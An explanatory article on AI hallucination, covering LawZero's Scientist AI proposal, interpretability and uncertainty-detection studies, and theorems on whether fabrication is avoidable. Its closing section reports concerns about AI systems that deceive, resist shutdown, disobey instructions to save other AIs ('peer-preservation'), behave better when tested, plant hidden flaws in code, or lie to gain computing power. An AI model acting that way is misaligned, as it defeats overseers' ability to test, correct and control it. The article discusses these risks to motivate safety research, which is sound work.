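In both cases, the Predictor's answer differs from the posterior by more than 0.05, or ρ/2. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the share of questions with an error above a shrinking bound falls to zero. Once the bound is below 0.05, every failure is among those questions, so the share of failures also falls to zero. The same argument works for any other tolerance.

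The proof is valid but short, because it assumes most of what it concludes. This is a little like assuming that a student's answers will get ever closer to the answer key, then concluding that large mistakes will disappear. The open question is whether any practical training method would make the Predictor converge in this way. The result also gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to calculate how much computation would be enough.

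Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the share of failures among the questions people ask, so the system could remain overconfident on unusual ones. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment tests it under new conditions.

The posterior can also be wrong. If the trial of Coldex had been fraudulent and the data contained no sign of this, the posterior could assign high probability to a false conclusion, and a Predictor that matched it would count as a success. More computation cannot supply facts missing from the data. For an unrecorded birthday, it would only bring the estimated probability of each date closer to 1 in 365.

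### The meaning of "true"

The accuracy argument rests on several other assumptions. At least one theory the system can express must describe the world correctly. More data must reveal more about its causes, and nobody can have selected the data to steer the system's answers. The same causal laws must hold in the future as in the past. The Predictor must also come to interpret statements the way people mean them, which may be the hardest of these conditions to check.

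The variable labeled "Coldex shortens colds" could come to represent a different claim, such as "reputable sources say that Coldex shortens colds", which would explain many of the same records. The system would then report reputable opinion as if it were truth. This is part of a wider problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has inferred.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words appear in many records, including measurements, translations, paraphrases and contradictions. A wrong meaning might fit some of these records, but it would rarely fit them all and would make the overall explanation longer. They call this a partial solution, because the network might contain information that never appears in its verbal statements. The argument also seems weaker where reputable opinion and truth nearly always agree in the data, since little would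 then distinguish the two meanings.

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this by giving the Predictor pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said. Other tests would check that paraphrases and translations receive the same probability, and that a statement and its contradiction do not both receive high probabilities.

### Objections and replies

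Outside mathematics and science, most text consists of claims, and few records would show directly whether those claims are true. The Predictor might therefore have little practice in judging facts about history, politics or people's lives. Bengio and colleagues answer that the required latent variables provide this practice, because the system must estimate whether each claim is true. Records also name their sources, so the system can learn which sources are reliable. For instance, it could compare a newspaper's weather reports with measurements and use the result to judge the newspaper's other reporting.

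This reply is plausible when a source can be checked on similar claims. It is less convincing for a newspaper that is careful about the weather but careless about politics. There the Predictor should give an uncertain answer, which would be honest but not very informative.

Some claims, such as moral judgments, may have no definite truth value. The design records that a person said "torture is wrong" without deciding whether moral statements can be true. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value.

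Another objection is that exact Bayesian inference is infeasible. Bengio and colleagues agree, and say that their guarantees describe what happens as data and computation grow without limit. In practice, they would leave a margin for error and have the predictor abstain when uncertainty is large.

But a margin only helps if the system can estimate roughly how wrong it might be. The 2025 proposal compares the search for good theories to a nearly blind person looking for mountains with only an altimeter, who can measure the height of the current spot but never be sure of having found every peak. If a system never considers the theory that the five websites copied one another, its estimate for Coldex could be far too high without any sign of trouble. Bengio and colleagues would give the system all existing scientific theories as candidates. This would keep it from overlooking ideas that scientists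 have already had, but it could still miss new ones.

Contextualization does not yet have a finished algorithm. The 2026 paper specifies what it must achieve but leaves the method open. A program would have to find the claims in ordinary text and identify who made each one, which is hard with irony, nested quotations, and articles that do not name their sources. If a language model did this work, it could hallucinate a source or treat a joke as a claim, and the error would enter the training data as a true record.

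Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and propose precautions to limit the damage. The program would treat a record as a communication act unless it had good reason not to. Quality checks would flag suspicious records, and the system would become less certain or abstain where the data were doubtful. These precautions should help with isolated mistakes, but they would help less with an error the program makes consistently. The paper also does not rule out deliberate attacks on the contextualization program.

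The Explainer is a generative model that proposes statements, so it can also invent things. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the two components the generator and the estimator, accept that it may produce misleading arguments. They think this does not matter as long as the Predictor evaluates those arguments neutrally. The approach comes from computer science, where a trustworthy program with limited powers can check the work of a more powerful, untrusted program.

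Suppose the Explainer makes up a trial of 5,000 people in which Coldex halved the length of colds. A real trial with that result might raise the probability that Coldex works from about 12% to 95%. If the Predictor gives the trial a 1% chance of being real, the final answer rises by less than a percentage point, but if it gives the trial a 50% chance, the answer rises above 50%. The protection therefore depends on how well the Predictor can detect fabrications.

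The Predictor also can't correct for a statement that the Explainer never proposes. If the Explainer hadn't suggested that the websites copied a press release, the answer about Coldex might have stayed at 40%. Users could also mistake an invented trial for a real one if the system showed the Explainer's statements without their probabilities.

### What LawZero has built

The design is still largely a proposal. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed adapting existing language models in the short term to generate explanations and estimate risks, and using them as safety checks on other AI systems. In the long term, they planned to train Scientist AI from scratch. Starting from an existing language model would be easier, but the system could inherit that model's tendency to imitate people. The 2026 paper also specifies that the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model.

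Some of the methods have been used for years on a smaller scale. Generative flow networks, for example, learn to produce candidates in proportion to a score, such as how well a theory fits the data and how simple it is. Researchers have used them to infer networks of causes and effects. By early 2025, they had done this only in narrow domains, where theories were short enough for a network much smaller than a leading language model. In 2024, Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues used the method to fine-tune language models, treating the reasoning steps as latent variables. This is probably the closest existing work to the Explainer, but it did not include training on contextualized data.

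LawZero does not appear to have published an experiment on contextualized training. Its research page lists one experimental study, by Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues. They altered the internal activity of existing language models while the models processed a particular sentence, and found that the models could often identify which sentence was affected. The study is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is being trained, but it did not test whether models state facts accurately. The list is incomplete, since it omits the 2026 paper, but that paper also leaves tests of contextualization and of the Predictor's caution to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and that they plan to test each component at increasing scales.

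Researchers could run a useful first experiment without building the whole system. They could train one copy of a small network on a set of documents and another on contextualized versions of them, with many copies of a few false claims added to both sets. If contextualization works as intended, the second network should learn that many sources make these claims without becoming much more confident that they are true. Bengio and colleagues suggest a related shortcut: fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective. This could show whether the approach improves accuracy before anyone pays for training from scratch, though they would not use the resulting model as the final Predictor.

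## Whether models register what they do not know

LawZero wants a new kind of system to estimate what is true, but an ordinary language model may already contain some information about whether it has the fact needed to answer a question. If so, developers may only need to train the model to use that information, for example by rewarding it for abstaining. Otherwise, such training cannot generalize to new questions, and the system needs another signal of missing knowledge, such as a database search that can return no results.

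GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which suggests that a model can have some information about what it does not know. Researchers have since looked for this information in how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question several times, and in the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt.

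### A default tendency to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. A single artificial neuron often plays several unrelated roles, which makes activations hard to read. The researchers therefore trained a second network to approximate Haiku's activity with 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. They labeled features by looking at the texts that activate them, then traced how features strengthen or weaken one another.

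Haiku did not recognize the name Michael Batkin. It completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and gave no sport. In the second case, a group of "can't answer" features was active. Features that respond to almost any question from a user activate this group, so declining seems to be the default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball".

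Lindsey and colleagues then tested this explanation by altering the features. When they activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the changes generally had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published cases where it worked.

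The mechanism can also fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When asked for one by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it declined. Some known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined for him too. Haiku apparently recognized Karpathy's name without knowing any of his papers well enough to give a correct title, and that recognition turned off the refusal that would have prevented the error.

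### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types of name, some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the unknown-name features responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which was presented as a Beatles song.

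Strengthening that feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening a known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama.

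Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which had not yet learned to decline questions. The same features controlled refusals in the chat model, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behavior. This is good evidence for keeping the current architecture and improving the training.

The researchers also looked for a feature that could predict errors when a model did answer. The best one in Gemma 2B was typically active in text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Its AUROC was 73%, which means that if one wrong answer and one right answer were picked at random, the feature would rank the wrong one as riskier 73% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

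### The signal in newer models

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka applied a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, to the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In the largest model of each family, the probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 86% to 93%.

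Only Google's Gemma-4-12B used this information to decline requests. It refused 246 of 400 requests about invented names, while the largest models of the other three families refused none. One of them, Qwen3-14B, answered every time when asked about 240 real people and cities, but its answers were mostly correct for only 7 of them. Gemma refused more than half of the requests about real people but only 3% of those about real cities.

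In a second experiment, Brzezinka added a "familiarity" pattern to Gemma's activations at a single layer, or subtracted it. Subtracting enough of it raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Random patterns of the same strength never produced a refusal and often reduced the output to nonsense. The results agree with the earlier work on Gemma 2, although the experiment covered only athletes and one model.

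Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models still answer when such a signal is present. They gave ten models questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that did not contain the answer, and questions for which they had removed a necessary document. They then compared the model's scores for two possible first words of each reply, the most likely one to begin an answer and the most likely one to begin an admission of ignorance. The difference between these scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 81%. But for 27% of the unanswerable questions, the word that began an answer still had the higher score. This share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

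The team traced this choice to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. The components that push a model toward answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push it toward abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the choice. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold mostly replaced one kind of mistake with the other: the share of unanswerable questions that models answered fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions they declined rose from 32% to 42%.

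Reading the components separately worked better. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components' activity, and the share of correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%. A classifier trained on randomly chosen components was right only 69% of the time. The share of answerable questions wrongly declined fell from 32% to 13%. The published figures imply that half the questions were unanswerable and that the new classifier failed to flag about 25% of those, compared with 30% before. Most of the gain therefore came from fewer needless refusals. The results may not apply to facts a model never learned, such as an unknown birthday, because the content of the test questions can show that they have no answer.

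### Semantic entropy

Someone without access to a model's activations can still ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Answers can have the same meaning but different wording, such as "2002" and "He finished it in 2002". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they disagree.

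Their program first samples several answers, usually ten. A language model then checks pairs of answers. If each implies the other, given the question, they go into the same group. In the simplest version, the probability of a meaning is the share of answers in its group. (The standard version also uses the model's token probabilities.) The semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of meaning i. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the year of Kalai's dissertation, giving 2002 five times, 2005 three times and 2007 twice. The entropy is

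−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 ≈ 1.03 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. A system could decline to answer, or search the web, whenever the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold. Declining here would prevent an error, since all three years are wrong, but it would not reveal the right one.

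The program can also group answers incorrectly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The program treated these as different meanings, so it reported uncertainty about a correct answer.

The original tests used six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 79%, compared with 69% for entropy over exact wordings, 69% for a trained probe, and 70% for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

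*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on newer models and 17 datasets. The table shows the average AUROC on question answering for four of them: semantic entropy, stated confidence (the model's own estimate in words or numbers), perplexity (how improbable the answer's tokens were) and SAPLMA (a trained probe).

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
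|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 62.5% | 66.0% | 59.0% | 58.7% |
| Stated confidence | 68.5% | 63.0% | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| Perplexity | 76.0% | 71.2% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| SAPLMA | 81.0% | 76.0% | 80.9% | 74.0% |

Semantic entropy did much worse here than in 2024, even though it needs several extra answers and perplexity needs none. Differences between the tests partly explain this. Li and colleagues sampled five answers instead of ten and included multiple-choice and reading questions. Farquhar and colleagues had withheld the source passages so that models had to rely on memory. SAPLMA also had the advantage of training on examples from each dataset it was tested on. Even so, no detector was best in every test, and SAPLMA's AUROC on summaries was only 57% to 67%.

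Semantic entropy still seems useful for questions of recall. In Brzezinka's tests, it predicted wrong answers about real people and cities with an AUROC of 76% to 81% on all four models. On Nguyen and colleagues' unanswerable questions, it averaged about 53%, hardly better than chance.

### What the signals miss

If the model had answered 2002 all ten times, the semantic entropy would have been 0 and the method would have missed the false date. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot detect such errors, which may occur, for example, when a model repeats a common misconception from its training data every time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with token probabilities, because each catches some errors that the other misses, but reports that hallucinations a model repeats with confidence are still hard to identify.

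A related problem in long answers is that a model can become less uncertain after its first unsupported claim. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy for the first unsupported claim in a run and for those that directly followed it. In four Qwen3 models, it was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims, which were almost four times as numerous. Once a biography contains a false employer, the model can continue consistently with that employer, so its answers vary less. The model's uncertainty about the next token also rose at the first unsupported claim but fell by half within one token, while its disagreement with a larger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. A detector that uses only the model's own uncertainty may therefore miss the later errors if it doesn't catch the first.

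Models also fabricate when they have the relevant knowledge. Chakrabarti cites 2025 research by Simhi and colleagues that found fabrications about facts the models knew. Chakrabarti also attributes many errors in long answers to the step that picks each word, after the model has ranked the candidates correctly. For example, sampling can pick a wrong city even when the right one has the highest probability. GPT-4 also falsely claimed that 13 divides 9677, but rejected that claim when asked about it separately.

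A detector of missing knowledge won't reliably catch such errors, because the model has the knowledge. If a probe correctly indicates that the model knows a city, the system will let the model answer, and the answer may still be wrong. Rephrasing the question or checking each claim separately would work better. Semantic entropy can help if the wrong answer comes from chance in sampling, since repeated answers would then differ. For confabulations, where no rewording of the question brings out the right answer, Kim and colleagues found that the best uncertainty-based methods were those that read the model's internal activity.

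Another weakness of probes is that they may learn something that only happens to accompany ignorance in their training examples. In Brzezinka's data, a classifier given only the letters of a name separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 79%. The probes did better, but part of their success could come from the spelling of the invented names.

A probe that relies on the shortcut can then fail on a new kind of question. The trained probe in Farquhar and colleagues' study got worse when its training questions came from other datasets, while semantic entropy needs no training. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier transferred better. It improved decisions in every model on two new datasets, but by an average of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 12.2 on the original ones. Brzezinka trained probes on questions in one language and tested them on different names in the other. Probes on the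 Polish-specialized Bielik models kept nearly all their accuracy, but those on the two Gemma-4 models kept only 74% to 93%. Using fewer, more interpretable features may help. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports that the 100 features its detector uses work better than statistics of the raw activations when the subject changes.

### Acting on an imperfect signal

A probe that works before the model starts writing is well suited to deciding when to look something up. It needs only one pass through the network, whereas semantic entropy needs several complete answers and another model to compare them. When a probe is used this way, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary search, which usually does much less harm than withholding a right answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Chen and colleagues that makes the same kind of estimate as a probe from internal activations,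 without any training.

Abstention alone would achieve less. In Brzezinka's tests, Bielik-11B was wrong on 84% of the names. The probe let a system rank the questions by risk and answer the safest first. The error rate, averaged over all possible stopping points, was still 70%, about the same as with semantic entropy. Ranking helped, but too few of the model's answers were correct for any ranking to bring that average below 50%.

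The probe's scores also need adjusting before anyone can treat them as probabilities of error. Brzezinka trained the probe to recognize real names, and its raw probabilities were off by 41 to 64 percentage points on average when used to estimate whether an answer would be wrong. A model can register that a musician exists without having learned any useful facts about them. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the familiarity score also hardly rose with a name's popularity, so it did little to distinguish famous people from the obscure ones about whom models have the least information.

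A usable signal of what a model does not know exists before the model learns to decline, and some models already act on it. This is the most encouraging result for developers who want to keep the current architecture, because training could make more models act on the signal, and a system could use it to trigger a search. These changes would reduce made-up claims about unfamiliar people and things, but they would not do the job LawZero intends for its Predictor, because a model can be familiar with a false claim and repeat it every time.

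## Whether any architecture can avoid fabrication

Several theorems that writers often summarize as proof that hallucination is inevitable concern different tasks and count different things as errors. No new architecture could eliminate hallucination if it were inevitable for every possible system, but some of the theorems cover only certain systems. Kalai and colleagues' minimum error rate, for example, applies only to models that imitate a distribution of text. Other theorems cover every computer program, but under stricter requirements for what the program must do.

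### A truth built to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as any program that always stops and gives an answer, and the truth as a function that assigns exactly one correct answer to every possible question. In their sense, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one of these infinitely many questions differently from that function. The wrong answer doesn't have to be plausible.

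Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor developed in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of models, which counts each stage of training as a separate model, and a numbered list of questions. It then defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. In this small example, the answers are numbers, and the correct one is always the number on the diagonal plus one:

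| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **7** | 4 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 7 | **5** | 2 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 4 | **9** |
| Correct answer | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. The list can include every program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. According to Xu and colleagues, this covers all current language models. With a small change to the proof, each model makes infinitely many errors. If the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of models 1 through n, then model 3 is wrong about question 3 and every question after it. The same construction works against any single program, even one with no time limit.

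The proof starts with a set of models and then defines a truth that contradicts them. It therefore shows that every model fails in some imaginable world, but not that it fails on questions people ask in the real one. A pocket calculator fails in the same sense, because 3 + 8 is not 11 in some of these worlds. Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but this does not show that the truth defined in the proof describes anything real.

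They also name some real tasks that language models cannot do. Listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet means writing 2ⁿ strings, over a trillion when n is 40, so no polynomial-time model can do it for every n. But replying that the list is too long is not hallucination in the usual sense.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas object that this definition makes impossibility easy to prove, because it requires a model to work out an entire function from finitely many examples. For example, a model that has seen the start of a sequence of zeros and ones cannot know the next digit if either could follow.

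Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their theorem does not apply to systems that get information about the truth from outside their training examples, such as from a database. But a model with a fixed database is still a program, so their construction would also work against the combined system unless the database had the right answer to every question someone might ask.

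### Valid output and full coverage

Another group of theorems requires a model only to produce new valid statements, not to answer every question. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes this as a game. An adversary secretly chooses a set of valid statements from a list of candidate sets and reveals its members one at a time. The model is given the list but isn't told which set was chosen. After each example, it has to produce a valid statement that it has not yet seen, and it gets no feedback.

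In a simplified version of one of their examples, the statements are whole numbers. Either all whole numbers are valid, including the negative ones, or only those from some starting point upward. Suppose the model has seen 5, 3 and 8. Every possible set that includes these numbers also includes all the numbers above 3, so the model can safely write 4 or 12. Writing 2 could be wrong, because the valid numbers might start at 3.

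Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a model can eventually produce only valid statements if each candidate set is infinite and the sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. After t examples, their algorithm looks at the first t candidates and discards any that do not contain all the examples. It then picks out each remaining candidate that lies entirely inside every earlier remaining candidate, and writes from the last one it picked. After enough examples, the true set is among those picked, and any picked set later in the list lies inside it, so everything the algorithm writes is valid. The algorithm cannot detect when it has reached this point, and it may end up writing from ever smaller parts of the true set.

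The example with whole numbers shows why this loss of range can be unavoidable. A model that writes only numbers above the smallest example it was given never makes a mistake, but if all whole numbers are valid, it always leaves out infinitely many of them. A model that writes any whole number would cover them all, but it makes mistakes if the valid numbers start at 3.

Switching between the two strategies does not help. The adversary can show 3, 4, 5 and so on until the model stops writing numbers below 3. The model must eventually stop, because otherwise it would make mistakes forever if the valid numbers started at 3. The adversary then shows 2 and carries on upward until the model stops writing numbers below 2, then shows 1, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so all of them are valid, yet the model repeatedly stops writing some of them.

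Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for most collections of interest, even if the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. It arises whenever a model cannot identify the true set from valid examples alone. Their proof covers every system that writes one token at a time, including one that calls tools such as a code interpreter or a diffusion model. Later work, including *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), extended the result to other kinds of generator.

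The conflict disappears if the model also receives labeled examples of invalid statements. In the number game, it would eventually learn whether 2 is valid and could then cover the whole set without mistakes. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, which can show a model what not to say. Giving up full coverage is another option, and they cite a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a substantial part of the valid set.

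*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows a model to keep making mistakes forever but limits how often it makes them. Raising the limit makes generation possible for more collections of languages, but for some it remains impossible at any limit below 100%. Those collections must be uncountable (their languages can't be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm works for every countable collection.

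### Abstaining and rare errors

Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers some questions from a database, others with a calculator, and the rest with "I don't know", so it does not fabricate. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they conclude that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, "I don't know" would be an error whenever the ground-truth function gives a different answer. The two groups therefore disagree partly because they define "hallucination" differently.

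Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, studies how many yes-or-no questions in mathematics a system can answer without ever being wrong if it may abstain. A formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest open. No program that always stops can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. Its "yes" answers would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and a classical theorem shows that no such program can do this. A program that always stops and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes.

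A program could instead search for a proof and a refutation of a statement at the same time and answer when it found one. It would never give a wrong answer, but if neither existed, it would run forever without outputting "I don't know".

Imamura notes that this limit does not apply to simpler theories. In Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, an algorithm can in principle determine whether any statement is true. Xu and colleagues still list it as prone to hallucination, because the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. A system can avoid such errors by abstaining when it runs out of time, but it then leaves some questions unanswered.

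A system that gets infinitely many questions wrong may still rarely make a mistake in use. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users see an error only about once in every million questions (2²⁰).

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, given enough good data. The method works whatever the truth is and whichever questions people tend to ask. It is deliberately crude, memorizing every question and answer in the training data and returning an empty string for any other question.

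The theorem requires every answer in the training data to be correct, and the training questions to come from the same distribution as the users' questions. It can also require an impossible amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about language. They conclude that the diagonal argument cannot explain the hallucinations people actually see, so the cause must be the data or the algorithm. They do not recommend memorization in practice.

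This result is a good reply to Xu and colleagues, but it does not show that anyone could collect enough data. It looks better if an empty string counts as abstention, although Suzuki and colleagues generally count it as a hallucination. The memorizing program then never states a falsehood as long as its records are correct, and more data only lets it answer more questions.

Limited memory may be another source of error. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) links hallucination to the most efficient use of memory in a program that tests whether an item belongs to a set. Such a limit should matter less when a system has more storage, which is a reason to keep facts in an external database.

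### What the theorems rule out

Each of the main theorems rules out a combination of goals:

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Closely matching the distribution of text without errors about arbitrary facts that are missing from the training data | Training for a different objective, or abstaining |
| Xu and colleagues | One program that answers every question correctly whatever the truth turns out to be | Being right about the questions people ask, or abstaining |
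| Kalavasis and colleagues | Learning to produce everything valid and nothing invalid from valid examples alone, for most collections | Leaving out some valid statements, or learning from labeled errors |
| Imamura | Always stopping, never being wrong, and answering everything that a rich mathematical theory settles | Abstaining on some statements that have an answer |

None of these results rules out a useful system that never fabricates. They apply regardless of a system's internal design, so a new architecture cannot avoid them if developers keep the same combination of goals. Developers can still choose which goal to give up, and a better design can reduce what they lose by doing so.

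### One unseen birthday

Suppose that Ana Holt, an invented person, was born on 14 May, and that the training data do not mention her. Other people's birthdays do not reveal hers, so without more information, no architecture can name the right date more than about once in 365 attempts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an abstract version of this problem, in which two candidate sets contain the same strings beginning with "a" but different strings beginning with "b". If every example so far begins with "a", no number of them shows how to continue a prompt that begins with "b".

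The table compares four designs in that case and in a second case, where the only record of her birthday in the data wrongly gives 3 March.

| Design | No record | One false record | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated base model | Names a date, which is wrong 99.7% of the time | Says 3 March if it has learned the record | Accuracy on facts it has not seen |
| Model penalized for errors | Abstains | Says 3 March if it trusts what it learned | Right answers it was unsure about |
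| Retrieval system | Abstains | Says 3 March and cites the record | Answers that are not on record |
| Truth predictor | Gives each date about 0.27% | Gives 3 March a high probability | A definite answer |

When there is no record of a person's birthday, even a tiny penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so its expected score is negative if a wrong answer loses more than 1/364 of a point. With a one-point penalty, the expected score is about −0.995. But the model has to detect that it hasn't learned the date, and the penalty also makes it withhold some right answers about birthdays it has only partly learned.

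A retrieval system can do better if its documents are newer than the training data and include the correct date. If the search finds nothing, the system still needs a rule or training that stops the model from guessing.

The truth predictor describes the evidence most precisely, but its answer is awkward to use. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot answering "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". The thresholds that Bengio and colleagues suggest also cause a problem. A system that reports "false" for any statement with a probability below 5% will report "false" for each of the 365 possible dates of Ana's birthday, including the right one. Each answer is very likely to be correct, but together they imply that Ana was not born on any day of the year. A better rule would consider all the dates together and report "unknown" when none of them is probable enough.

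### The same birthday with a false record

In the second case, the first three designs may all output 3 March. This is not fabrication, because none of them made up the date. Kalavasis and colleagues would not call it hallucination either, because they exclude errors copied from training data, but it is hallucination in the usual sense of the word. The program with a database and a calculator would also repeat a false entry in its database, so it can avoid fabrication and still hallucinate.

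When a model learns a wrong date from a false record, penalizing errors helps only if the graders know the right date. If their answer key comes from the same record, training rewards the mistake. Retrieval does not prevent the error but makes it easier to trace and correct.

A truth predictor would treat the record as a claim and consider how reliable its source is. Suppose the source gets 90% of birthdays right and its errors are spread evenly over the other dates. The predictor should then give the recorded date, 3 March, a probability of 90%, and the probability of the true date drops from 0.27% to about 0.03%. With a 95% threshold for reporting a date, the predictor would still report "unknown". If the source were right 99% of the time, it would report the false date as true.

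If another independent and equally reliable record gave 14 May, the predictor should give each of the two dates about 47% and divide the remaining 5% among the others. A retrieval system could also show the conflict by citing both records, but only if its search found both and the model's output included both dates instead of one.

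## Whether safety should come before scale

LawZero wants developers to build honesty into AI systems before making them much more capable. It worries mainly about what Bengio and colleagues call implicit agency, in which a system pursues goals that its designers never gave it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's summary of their paper, warns that such goals, learned from imitation or from rewards for approval, could lead to anything from flattery to deception and resistance to shutdown.

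On 16 April 2026, Bengio discussed the proposal with Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Bengio's example of an unintended goal was "peer-preservation", in which AI systems disobey instructions to save other AI systems from shutdown. Bengio thinks models learned this by imitating people, who protect others like themselves, since a model gains no obvious reward from it. Wiblin noted that skeptics can always say a model was playing a role. A model playing a role could still do harm, but its behavior would be weaker evidence of a lasting goal.

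Bengio thinks that honesty has to come before scale because it may be hard to add later. The most advanced models can detect when researchers are testing them and may behave better during the tests. If companies use such models to design the next generation, a deceptive model could plant hidden flaws in code that is too complicated for people to check. LawZero therefore wants to restrict what training can reward rather than rely on testing finished systems.

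### Predicting an outcome and causing it

Suppose a club pays a footballer for accurate forecasts of the team's results. The footballer could earn the money by predicting a defeat and then playing badly on purpose so that the team loses. Paying only for explanations of past matches would remove this incentive, because the footballer can't change their results.

An AI system can affect the world because people act on its answers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described a system that developers train to make as many accurate predictions as possible in the future. It could lie now to get more computing power, or help bring about a simpler, more predictable world.

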